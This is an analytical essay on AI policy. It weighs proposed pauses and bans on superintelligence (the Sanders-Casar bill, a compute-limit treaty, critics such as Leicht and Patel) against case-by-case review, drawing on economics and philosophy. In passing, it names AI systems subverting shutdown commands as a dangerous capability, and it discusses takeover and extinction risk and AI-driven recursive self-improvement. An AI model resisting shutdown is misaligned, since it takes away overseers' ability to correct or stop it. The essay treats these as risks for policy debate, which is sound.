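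Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of extinction, and that a pause would cut this to 2% but has a chance *q* of becoming permanent. If never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, the chance of a terrible outcome after a pause is *q* + 0.02(1 − *q*), which is below 10% only when *q* is below about 8%. If never building it is one-tenth as bad as extinction, the pause is better unless it is certain to become permanent.

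Grace thinks *q* is low because, she writes, if AI is so good, people are not going to forget about it. She compares people who worry that *q* is high to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She also admits that their view seems so strange to her that she may be missing something. The argument about investors doesn't really show that *q* is high. If computing keeps getting cheaper, restarting gets cheaper too, so an AI winter would more likely delay superintelligence by decades than prevent it forever. People who are ill now could still die before the delay ends.

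Leading supporters of a halt agree that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a great loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, once wanted to build AI as quickly as possible himself. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he writes that he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. He denies that the choice is now or never, and he thinks people can have the benefits only if they take the time to do the job properly.

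Supporters of speed have proposed blanket rules of their own. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Its supporters feared that fifty different sets of rules would hold back American companies. The freeze would have suspended sensible laws along with bad ones, without anyone comparing them. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Many senators mainly objected to taking away state protections before federal ones could replace them, so the vote wasn't a rejection of fast AI development.

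### Who gets to say no?

The freeze would have moved decisions about AI away from state legislatures. Many supporters of a halt complain more broadly that the public has never had a chance to decide whether companies should build superintelligence at all.

Freethink's *In humanity’s dance with technology, people lead. Always* discusses Ezra Klein's remark that people are used to technology "just being adopted" without debate. The essay observes that Americans constantly argue about what a technology will lead to, but hardly ever about whether they want it. People were astonished when the investor Charlie Munger said that the government should ban cryptocurrency. Yet rulers in earlier centuries often banned labour-saving inventions when workers objected, so societies can refuse a technology, even if Americans have largely forgotten this.

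Case-by-case evaluation can make this worse. A school board, a hospital or a regulator can refuse a particular program, but none of them can decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. If public bodies discuss only how to use AI products, they leave the laboratories to decide what to build. Sanders made this complaint in a September press release, which objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". In *The perpetual technological cage*, one signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence argues on grounds of fairness that, without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains.

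The press release also lists promises by the companies. Meta said that it would "stop development" if it could not operate its technology safely, OpenAI said that it would halt, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause the growth of its models or delay their release. So the companies have already accepted that development should stop under some conditions. The sponsors dispute whether the companies should be the ones to judge when those conditions are met.

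The right to refuse a technology is also a right to accept it, so this argument supports a public decision but not a particular outcome. It is also unclear which public should decide. American voters can't speak for patients in India who might gain from a new medicine, or for people in China who would share the danger. Freethink's history also gives the other side some support. The essay accepts a theory that Britain industrialised first because its rulers were the first to stop siding with opponents of new machines. People who refuse a technology may be giving up something that would have made their grandchildren much better off.

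Some people in AI policy worry about involving the public at all. Grace says they treat the public as a wild god that someone might wake, with unpredictable results. She thinks the danger is small.

### Isn't a ban also a judgement on the merits?

Someone who prefers to judge particular changes could say that supporters of a ban do the same, since they have weighed the benefits and harms of one proposed change, building superintelligence, and decided against it. This is largely right. MIRI's argument is entirely about the merits of that change, and it would fail if somebody found a reliable way to align superintelligent systems. Yudkowsky plainly isn't against change as such.

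But this reply doesn't settle whether to review superintelligent systems one at a time. That depends on whether they differ in ways a reviewer could detect in time. AI programs in general do, which is why a single verdict on all of them would lose a lot of good. But if every superintelligence built with present methods has the same hidden fault, separate reviews only give people more chances to approve one by mistake. Someone could accept both points and still not know which applies to the next frontier model, and much of the dispute is about that.

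The draft treaty combines a ban with case-by-case evaluation. It classifies training runs by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Countries would prohibit all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

Even if everyone agreed on the merits, people could still disagree about who has the authority to decide. A majority might refuse superintelligence because people want to keep running their own affairs, even if experts could show that machines would run them better. Experts could say the public is mistaken about its own interests, but someone who believes in democracy may think the public is entitled to make that mistake.

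### What exactly would the law ban?

By September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had proposed bans on superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, shows how hard such a ban is to word.

The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence in two ways (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first definition is much wider than the usual meaning, since AI need only match people, and only across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say today's best models already meet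 it.

The bill also bans what it calls precursors, which Del Schlangen examines in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of these traits, and internal use counts as deployment.

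Schlangen's best evidence against the bill comes from its sponsors, who said when they introduced it that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, frontier models already have two of the banned traits. Lawyers could argue about what it means to accelerate research "greatly". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. But as Schlangen notes, the ban covers any system that can automate research, however much it speeds that research up.

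The wording matters more because of the penalties. A person could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves it. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, in which someone knowingly takes a serious risk of breaking the law without intending to. The ban includes possession, so it might apply to anyone who has downloaded a sufficiently capable model.

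A petition on the campaign site Resistbot defends the bill by arguing that laws often regulate categories whose limits only experts can interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act (Resistbot, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The petition attributes this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It is a good answer to people who want a perfectly sharp line before they pass any law, but it doesn't answer Schlangen, who complains that the line is clear enough and that existing systems are on the wrong side of it.

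Supporters could reply that they mean to include existing systems, since the bill also pauses advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. But then they should say that it bans the frontier models of 2026, many of which people use every day, as well as future ones. The sponsors' summary might allow some of these models if they were changed, since the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting commands to shut down. Developers might be able to train that behaviour out of a model, but it is harder to see how they could remove the ability to do AI research, which comes largely from being good at programming and mathematics.

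Some critics accept much of the bill but reject the permanent ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years and asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the bill goes too far. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, possibly for years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better, but he objects to a ban that is permanent and adopted by the United States alone. Its permanence also separates the bill from other calls for a halt, such as the Statement on Superintelligence and the draft treaty, which would both allow superintelligence once certain conditions hold. Taken literally, the bill would rule out superintelligence forever, an outcome Yudkowsky calls a tragedy, although a later Congress could repeal the ban.

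In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes. Recursive self-improvement is close to the closed loop of AI research that Narayanan wants to regulate, so a sceptic about superintelligence and a sponsor of the ban now have a similar target. They would still need to define it, since the phrase appears once in the present bill, without a definition.

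### Could anyone enforce a halt?

Scher and colleagues would enforce their treaty through controls on computer chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Governments would find the existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and inspect how their owners use them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

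The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, sixteen of them would perform about 2 × 10²³ in a year. A hidden cluster of this size, the largest permitted, would therefore need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters could reach it in under three weeks if linked efficiently, so inspectors would have to look for networks of small sites as well as large ones.

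The treaty would limit training runs to a quarter of the computing power used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. A fixed limit would also become weaker over time. If better methods let developers get the same results with a third of the computing power each year, after three years a run at the limit would achieve what used to take 27 times as much. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on algorithms. Research is much harder to police than chips, because a few people can do it with a whiteboard. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

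Their plan was to stop before AI systems could automate AI research. A year later, METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already considerably speeding up that research. The treaty may still be worth having, but part of what it was meant to prevent has begun, and the team had warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

Any halt would also have to cover other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition led by both countries, which would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that refused. They acknowledge that the world would go without some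 useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the arrangement could create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### Would the pause that passes be worse than none?

The policy writer Anton Leicht opposes a pause even while accepting, for the sake of argument, that AI could be catastrophic. He made his case in *Press Play To Continue*, shortly after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed their moratorium on data centres. He thinks AI has so far developed in fairly lucky conditions. Progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up this arrangement, the industry that replaced it might be harder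 to govern.

His main argument is political. A pause could pass Congress only with the votes of people who worry about jobs, electricity, the environment or the power of technology companies, who far outnumber those worried about extinction. When legislators bargain over the details, the smaller group will lose. Congress might pass the pause but drop the export controls, or restrict the products companies sell but not what they develop in private. With an election coming, it would also pass the domestic part first and leave the treaty for later. Computing power, money and talent would then move abroad, perhaps to countries where voters have no say. A single country outside a treaty could become the new centre of development.

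This contradicts Grace's claim that badly designed rules mostly err in the less harmful direction. If Leicht is right, a badly designed pause could speed up the more dangerous projects and slow down the more careful ones. Scher and colleagues agree with him that a national pause would gain very little time, but they disagree with him about whether political pressure at home makes a treaty more likely, as MIRI hopes, or uses up the political energy a treaty would need.

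Events since then have weakened part of Leicht's case. He feared a pause that ignored internal development, but the September bill covers internal development and tells the government to seek international agreements. He also doubted that a radical proposal would help moderates, because no moderates were offering a gentler version, but by the autumn Amodei was offering one. His worry about timing still applies, since the bill's pause would begin at home before any other country had agreed to stop.

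Leicht's own plan starts with transparency, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers. A closely supervised market for independent testing would come next, followed by narrow rules for whatever problems the testers found. He expects this to take months to years. People who expect superintelligence within a couple of years may think the narrow rules would arrive too late.

Supporters of a halt sometimes answer that critics give up too easily. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak summarises an earlier essay in which Grace argued that people in AI set out to build something like a god, yet many of them dismiss any suggestion of slowing down as impossible or not worth trying. Grace is right that difficulty alone is a poor reason not to try, but her argument doesn't address Leicht's point that a failed attempt could do damage.

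### "Pause to do what?"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to a pause for a different reason. On 3 September 2026 Sanders quoted Patel's description of the OpenAI agents in a post calling for an immediate pause. Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026). He said he would support a pause to make sure the systems about to start an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) were closely monitored, well aligned and able to align their successors.

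Patel warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain, and that computing infrastructure would keep growing in the meantime. If the world's supply of AI chips doubled every year, a three-year pause would end with eight times as many chips as it began with. Companies could then make a much larger jump at once, with less time to study each stage. A pause that stopped companies from building data centres would reduce this problem in participating countries. The MIRI treaty would handle it by keeping the new chips under inspection, but that works only while the treaty lasts.

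Supporters of a pause have different answers to Patel's question. Sanders and Casar would use the time to set up an agency and write safety rules, which might take a year or two. Scher and colleagues would use it to solve the alignment problem, and accept that this could take decades. The agency could finish its rules on schedule before anyone had learned how to align a superintelligence, so people who agree on starting a pause may still disagree about when to end it.

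Patel and MIRI also disagree about what a pause could achieve. Patel wants to develop AI further before pausing, until systems are good enough to help align the next ones. MIRI's researchers think that nobody can yet tell whether such a helper is trustworthy, so using it to align its successor assumes the problem is already solved. Stopping too early wastes the pause if Patel is right, but waiting for better systems may mean stopping too late if MIRI is right. Patel's plan also requires somebody to recognise the last safe moment, which could be close, judging by METR's estimate.

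### Allies with the wrong reasons

People who join a campaign to slow AI will find allies whose arguments seem bad. Suppose a woman wants to slow AI because she fears that it will help ordinary people create pandemics or help governments watch everyone. At a meeting, she hears that data centres use too much water, that chatbots make mistakes and that computers will put an end to art. She thinks these objections are exaggerated, because people can build solar farms and desalination plants, human experts also make many mistakes, and earlier technology increased the number of artists. But if everyone at the meeting could choose only between speeding AI up and slowing it down, they would all choose to slow it down.

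Successful political movements usually need people with very different values, so she has a reason to keep quiet about bad arguments. But campaigners who seized on every possible harm have blocked housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops that she thinks the world needed, and she doesn't want to encourage that habit. Letting a bad argument about water pass may also make people trust her less when she talks about pandemics. She could correct the claims she thinks are false while making clear where she agrees.

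Case-by-case debate makes this easier for her. She can support a rule that makes laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA and oppose one against AI art without seeming inconsistent. The two sides in Lindblom's example of old-age insurance also didn't need to agree on anything further after the vote. People who pass a pause for different reasons, however, have to agree again on when to lift it. The data-centre moratorium has separate conditions on safety, workers' gains and electricity prices, so someone who cares about only one of them would have to wait for the others too. Someone concerned only with electricity prices, for example, would have to wait for a solution to alignment.

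## Can changes that are each acceptable add up to harm?

The case for a halt is mostly about one change, building superintelligence, which opponents think is too dangerous. Another objection to case-by-case evaluation is that reviewers could approve many changes, each for good reasons, and still leave everyone worse off. This objection would hold even if no single change were dangerous. Ezra Klein has a similar fear about many decisions that each look rational.

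### When separate verdicts are enough

Judging changes separately works if any group of changes is worth the sum of what each would be worth alone. Economists call such values additively separable. A reviewer can then approve every change with a positive value and refuse the rest, and no other selection does better. Neither the order of the changes nor the baseline matters, because each change is worth the same whatever else has happened.

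Interaction effects, like the one between the school's AI tutor and the cut in teachers' hours, break this condition. Suppose a hospital is choosing AI tools. Each tool by itself saves the staff one hour a day. Each pair of tools wastes 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours, because someone has to reconcile what the two report. A hospital with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the hours saved each day are

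V(*n*) = *n* − 0.05 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the waste eventually overtakes the savings.

Ana reviews each tool by asking what it would add to the hospital as it is now. The second tool saves another 57 minutes a day, the eleventh saves another 30 and the twentieth saves another 3. The twenty-first would save nothing more, so Ana stops at 20 tools. Together they save 10.5 hours a day, and no other number of tools would save more.

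Ben judges each tool by how much time it would save if the hospital had no others. By that measure the sixtieth tool saves an hour, just like the first, so he approves all 60. But the hospital's total savings peaked at 20 tools and were gone by the forty-first. With all 60, it loses 28.5 hours a day.

Ben's mistake was using an old baseline, not looking at one tool at a time, since Ana did that too and got the best possible result. She did so without taking a position on AI in hospitals, which is a good partial defence of case-by-case evaluation.

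Regulators often work like Ben. *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs* (Hoehn and Randall, 1985) describes how agencies split a large program into parts, ask separate research teams to value each part as if it were the only change, and add up the answers. When Hoehn and Randall tried this method on an air-quality policy, it overstated the total benefit by about 35%, and the benefits of particular parts by more than 400%.

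Hoehn and Randall proved that such errors don't cancel out over many policies, as long as agencies keep finding policies that look worthwhile on their own. People cannot pay more for all the policies together than they have. If a society has resources worth 1,000 units, and each new policy looks worth at least 2, the separate valuations will add up to more than 1,000 by the 501st policy, so they must overstate the true total. If extra policies also have real costs, some that pass the test will do more harm than good. Hoehn and Randall also made this argument in an essay reprinted as *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test* (1999). They suggest either valuing the whole package at once or, as Ana does, valuing each part in sequence against a world that the earlier parts have already changed.

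### What Ana would miss

Ana can count conflicts between tools only if the conflicts appear in time. If they take a while to show, so that the 20 newest tools always look harmless, she will keep approving tools until there are 40, which together save one hour a day.

A reviewer's authority also has limits. Three hospitals could share patients and records, each with a reviewer as careful as Ana. Each reviewer would count only the conflicts inside their own hospital and stop at 20 tools. If tools in different hospitals conflict as much as tools in the same one, the three hospitals would have 60 tools and lose 28.5 hours a day, the same as under Ben. None of the reviewers would have made a mistake they could find in their own hospital.

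Or the harm may fall on outsiders. If each tool also gives nearby family doctors 48 minutes of extra forms a day, Ana's 20 tools together add 5.5 more hours of work than they save, and the hospital should have stopped at four. But a committee that judged all the tools together and forgot the family doctors would have made the same mistake, so judging them one at a time isn't the cause.

Some harms don't build up gradually. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the example of a coffee cup on a table. Millions of small earthquakes a year only make it wobble, but a single large one would break it. This example supports people who favour small steps, because shocks below the cup's breaking point leave no damage to add up.

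Other safety margins do get used up. Suppose the hospital can survive a computer failure as long as at least 10 clerks remember how to run it on paper. It starts with 30, and each new tool lets it do without one of them. By this measure, the first 20 tools do no harm, but the 21st leaves the hospital unable to cope with a computer failure. Ana will refuse that tool if she knows the minimum is 10. If she doesn't know, she gets no warning from the first 20 approvals, since they would have gone equally well if the hospital had needed only five clerks.

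### A hundred small chances of disaster

Now suppose that the changes don't interact, but that each carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster nobody can undo. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through 100 changes safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance of disaster. After 1,000 changes, the chance of disaster is about 63%.

The reviewers who approved all 100 changes haven't necessarily made a mistake. Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units and each change brings a benefit of 2. A 0.1% chance of disaster is an expected loss of 1, so each change has an expected net benefit of 1. Together, the 100 changes bring a benefit of 200 against an expected loss of about 95, so approving all of them is also worthwhile.

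If each change brings only half a unit of benefit, however, reviewers should refuse them all. Reviewers who treat a 0.1% risk as zero will approve all hundred, and end up with 50 units of benefit against the same expected loss of 95. This mistake is easy to make because nobody can measure a 0.1% risk in a few dozen trials.

The figure of 9.5% depends on the risks being independent and constant, and real risks are seldom either. If all 100 changes rely on the same method, and the only danger is a 0.1% chance that the method has a flaw that would cause disaster at its first use, the total risk is 0.1%. If no two disasters could happen together, the total is 10%. As long as each change carries a 0.1% risk, the total must lie between 0.1% and 10%.

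But changes can also make one another more dangerous, which raises the 0.1% itself. Taleb and colleagues point to the 2008 financial crash. Banks had come to depend on one another so heavily that a shock in one place could spread everywhere, while statistics from the calm years since the 1980s made the system look safe.

Whether the risk rises or falls from one change to the next may matter most. Suppose the first change carries a 0.1% risk. If people learn from each change, so that each carries 10% less risk than the last, the total risk stays below 1% however many changes they make. If each change is instead 2% riskier than the last, because the systems are getting more capable, 100 changes carry a total risk of about 27%. People who trust small steps tend to expect something like the falling risk, and people who want a halt expect the rising one, but this calculation doesn't show which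 expectation is right.

Refusals add up too. If a regulator turns down 100 medicines that would each save 100 lives a year, 10,000 more people die each year, although no single refusal looks very important. A refusal can even raise the risk of disaster. Suppose other causes, such as pandemics, create a 0.2% chance of disaster every year, or 18% over a century. A new technology carries a one-time 0.1% risk of disaster but halves the yearly risk from other causes. Adopting it lowers the total risk over the century to just under 10%, but a reviewer who refuses anything with a 0.1% chance of disaster would refuse it.

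### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone who would go wrong even with Ana's method. A man wears a device that runs an electric current through his body. As White (2017) describes it, the dial goes from 0 to 1,000, and the man gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can never turn it back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers the higher setting and the money. But at 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10,000,000 to have the device turned off.

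The self-torturer's preferences are intransitive, so they don't form a consistent ranking. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Ana stopped at 20 tools because the next one added nothing to the hospital as it was. The self-torturer also compares each step with his present situation, but to him the next one always looks worth taking.

The self-torturer doesn't lack information, since he can try out the high settings before he starts, and his problem doesn't come from a conflict between different people's interests. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applies this lesson to the environment, arguing that even a perfectly united society could ruin its environment through steps that each seem negligible. Quinn thought the predicament was common, and Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his remark that "most of us are like him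 in one way or another".

One reply denies that the steps are harmless. Philosophy, et cetera (2011) points out that if each setting felt exactly the same as the next, 0 would feel exactly the same as 1,000. It doesn't, so some neighbouring settings must feel different even though the man can't tell them apart. He might detect the difference indirectly, by noticing that he can tell 41 from 0 but not 40 from 0. And if undoing all 1,000 steps is worth $10,000,000 to him, the average step does at least $10,000 worth of harm, so he can't have gained on every one. On this view, he makes the same mistake as reviewers who round 0.1% down to zero.

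This reply is convincing for harms like deaths or lost jobs, which are real whether or not anyone notices each addition. It is less convincing if pain is only what a person notices, as Quinn's puzzle seems to assume. In either case, the man needs a way to stop, and telling him that some unknown step is a bad deal doesn't give him one.

Quinn's own solution is that the man should make a plan before he starts. He should look at the whole dial, choose a reasonable place to stop, and stop there even though another $10,000 will look attractive. Quinn argues that he should keep to the plan because he has learned nothing new since making it. He knew then that he would be tempted, so the temptation gives him no reason to change the plan. He would have a reason to change it if the current turned out to be milder than it was in his trials.

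The stopping place will be somewhat arbitrary. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson says he would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, but that £40,000 or £60,000 would be reasonable too. People settle on eight hours' sleep or 2°C of global warming in the same way. This helps to answer the common complaint that nothing special happens at exactly the number chosen as a limit, such as the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty. Nothing special happens at any number on Quinn's dial either, and the man still has to stop somewhere. But he doesn't have to stop at zero, and he would be turning down a good deal if he refused the first $10,000 because he feared the thousandth step.

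Elson also notices that the puzzle applies to restraint. If Britain raised its aviation taxes slightly, some people might lose their jobs and the climate would hardly change. Judged alone, the tax fails, and so does each similar small measure. Case-by-case evaluation can therefore reject every useful restraint, just as it can approve every harmful step. A laboratory considering whether to slow down on its own faces the same calculation.

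### Choices that nobody voted on

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described people who, unlike the self-torturer, never see the full range of outcomes their choices could lead to. He called their situation the tyranny of small decisions. His example was the passenger trains that once served Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weathers, but many of their passengers went by car, bus or plane on fine days. Each traveller chose sensibly for each trip, but the railway lost too much money and stopped the service. People in Ithaca then had no reliable way to travel in bad weather.

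Suppose, with invented numbers, that the railway is losing $10,000 a year and that 1,000 residents would each pay $50 a year to know that the trains would be there in winter. Together they would pay $50,000, five times what the railway needs. But they can only buy tickets for particular journeys, and nobody asks them to pay for keeping the service available.

Kahn, quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), argued that a hundred consumers' separate choices can lead the market to make a large change that those same consumers might not have voted for if asked. Kahn attributed this to the "narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to the loss of good farmland, acid rain and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades.

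Kahn's argument helps explain why some people use chatbots every day and still tell pollsters they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. A person can ask a chatbot for help with a letter without favoring a world where everyone does so.

However, Kahn showed only that consumers *might* have voted against the result. Few people who gave up typewriters want them back. A claim that small decisions have led to something people don't want needs evidence of that beyond the decisions themselves. The remedy may also be small. A local tax could have paid for Ithaca's trains without anyone deciding whether cars were good for America, if somebody had seen the problem before the trains stopped.

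### Two reforms that fail alone

The interaction effects described so far have all been bad, but "The General Theory of Second Best", published in 1956 by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, applies to good ones as well. Textbooks list conditions for a perfectly efficient economy, such as companies competing in every market and polluters paying for the damage they do. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition fails and nobody can fix it, meeting more of the others can make things worse. According to Gradoz, the paper gave economists a general framework for a problem that had come up in many areas of their subject.

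Suppose a single company makes a chemical and can sell *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q* dollars each. Each unit costs $20 to make and causes $30 of pollution damage. Selling *Q* units is worth 50*Q* − *Q*²/2 dollars to society as a whole, after subtracting production costs and pollution damage. The company earns the most by selling 40 units at $60 each. A government could break up the monopoly so that competition lowers the price to cost, charge a pollution tax of $30 a unit, or do both.

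| Policy | Units sold | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 40 | $1,200 |
| Break up the monopoly | 80 | $800 |
| Tax the pollution | 25 | $937.50 |
| Do both | 50 | $1,250 |

Breaking up the monopoly alone loses $400, because competing companies make and pollute more. The tax alone loses $262.50, because the monopoly was already selling too little. Together the two reforms gain $50. A reviewer who judges each reform separately against the present situation, even with Ana's up-to-date baseline, will refuse both and miss the best policy.

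So the theory gives no general support to people who want fewer changes. According to Lipsey's summary in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), the theory shows that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on the context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* notes that adding another departure from the textbook conditions can even improve welfare. In the example, the monopoly is a departure that happens to keep pollution down.

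Blanket rules also depend on context. For example, Anton Leicht argues that Congress would pass a pause without the measures it needs. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theory of second best from economic policies to the principles behind them. Those principles could include judging each case on its merits, which may suit reviewers with plenty of time and information better than it suits real reviewers.

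Taken to its limit, the theory would make advice about any single policy impossible, because everything in an economy affects everything else a little. Economists have found several ways to avoid this. The textbook rules still hold where the faulty market has no effect on the one under reform, which is the separability condition again. Yew-Kwang Ng went further and defended the rules for officials who know too little to work out the interactions. He reasoned that if they can't tell whether the best tax is higher or lower than the textbook rate, the textbook rate is the safest guess.

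*Generality Versus Context-Specificity* disputes this, arguing that Ng's own assumptions imply that officials should maintain the status quo, and that under more realistic assumptions every decision depends on its context. The paper still finds valid uses for piecemeal analysis. With AI, it isn't clear what maintaining the status quo would mean. It could mean keeping today's systems as they are or keeping today's pace of change, which are almost opposite policies.

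### Ruin, and rules for whole classes

Taleb and colleagues argue that changes which risk ruin should not be judged by weighing their benefits against their harms. By ruin they mean a loss that nobody can recover from, as when a gambler loses everything or a species dies out. Someone who keeps taking even a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, so they conclude that society should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable". They also argue that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.

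The principle proposed by Taleb and colleagues reverses the burden of proof. If people suspect that an action could cause severe harm to the public, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues would apply this rule only where the harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, and would use cost-benefit analysis for everything else.

In "The Precautionary Principle", Nassim Taleb and his colleagues decide whether to weigh a technology's benefits and harms or severely limit it by asking how far the harm could spread, before estimating how likely it is. They would let governments weigh the benefits and harms of nuclear power because an accident, though potentially terrible, would cause only local damage if there were few nuclear plants. They would severely limit genetically modified crops as a class, because these can crossbreed with wild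 plants and in 2014 already made up almost 90% of American corn. They don't think testing each crop is enough, because researchers test a new protein without following its effects through the plant, the farm and people's diets. They also don't accept a record of safe crops as proof of safety, and compare it to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

The claim that ruin must come sooner or later is too strong. It is true if the risk stays the same each time, but the total risk can stay below 1% forever if each risk is 10% smaller than the last. The class of modified organisms also seems too broad. A sterile modified plant in a sealed greenhouse can't spread, so by the argument's own test it belongs with the nuclear power station. The argument supports a rule for the class of organisms that spread and can't be recalled, and someone has to examine particular organisms to find out which those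 are. The same would apply to AI, where a program that marks essays in one school differs from a powerful model that anyone can copy.

Taleb and colleagues are more persuasive about barriers. Where possible, they would divide a system into parts so that a failure in one cannot spread to the rest, and let people experiment freely inside each part. Such barriers come close to restoring separability. If the three hospitals' tools could not affect one another, three careful reviewers would again be enough.

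In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already attacked strong forms of precaution, which demand regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. He complained that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids both regulating and failing to regulate. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Ground-level ozone damages people's health but may protect them from skin cancer and cataracts.

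Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. In one form of this, which he calls "system neglect", people concentrate on one problem and miss the wider effects of regulating it. Critics of case-by-case evaluation make almost the same complaint about reviewers who approve products, and anyone who takes that complaint seriously has to apply it to bans too.

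Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. A person who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but the mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. This is a fair answer to most of Sunstein's examples, since a delay in approving a drug, for example, wouldn't cause global ruin.

The two works disagree about golden rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A to people who get too little. Sunstein suggests that refusing it may cause deaths, so precaution is also a reason not to refuse it. Taleb and colleagues answer that ordinary vitamin fortification is available, and they compare citing famine in favor of modified crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Fortification is a good answer only if it reaches the same people, which one has to check country by country.

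Restricting precaution to ruin doesn't help when both options carry a risk of ruin. If any chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad, then adopting the technology that halves the risk from pandemics and refusing it are both infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem for natural risks by treating some as practically zero, since life has survived them for billions of years. But that argument doesn't cover new dangers such as engineered pandemics. For those, someone has to estimate and compare the chances of ruin, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

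Sunstein accepts milder precaution. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. That is sensible when there is time to collect evidence, but Taleb and colleagues are right that evidence of ruin can come too late.

For superintelligence, then, much depends on whether refusing it also risks ruin. If only building it risks ruin, their principle clearly implies waiting for near-certainty. If a permanent pause would also be a kind of ruin, as wolajacy fears, both choices carry that risk, and people would have to compare the two risks, however uncertain their estimates.

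## Has AI caused harm that reviews of single changes missed?

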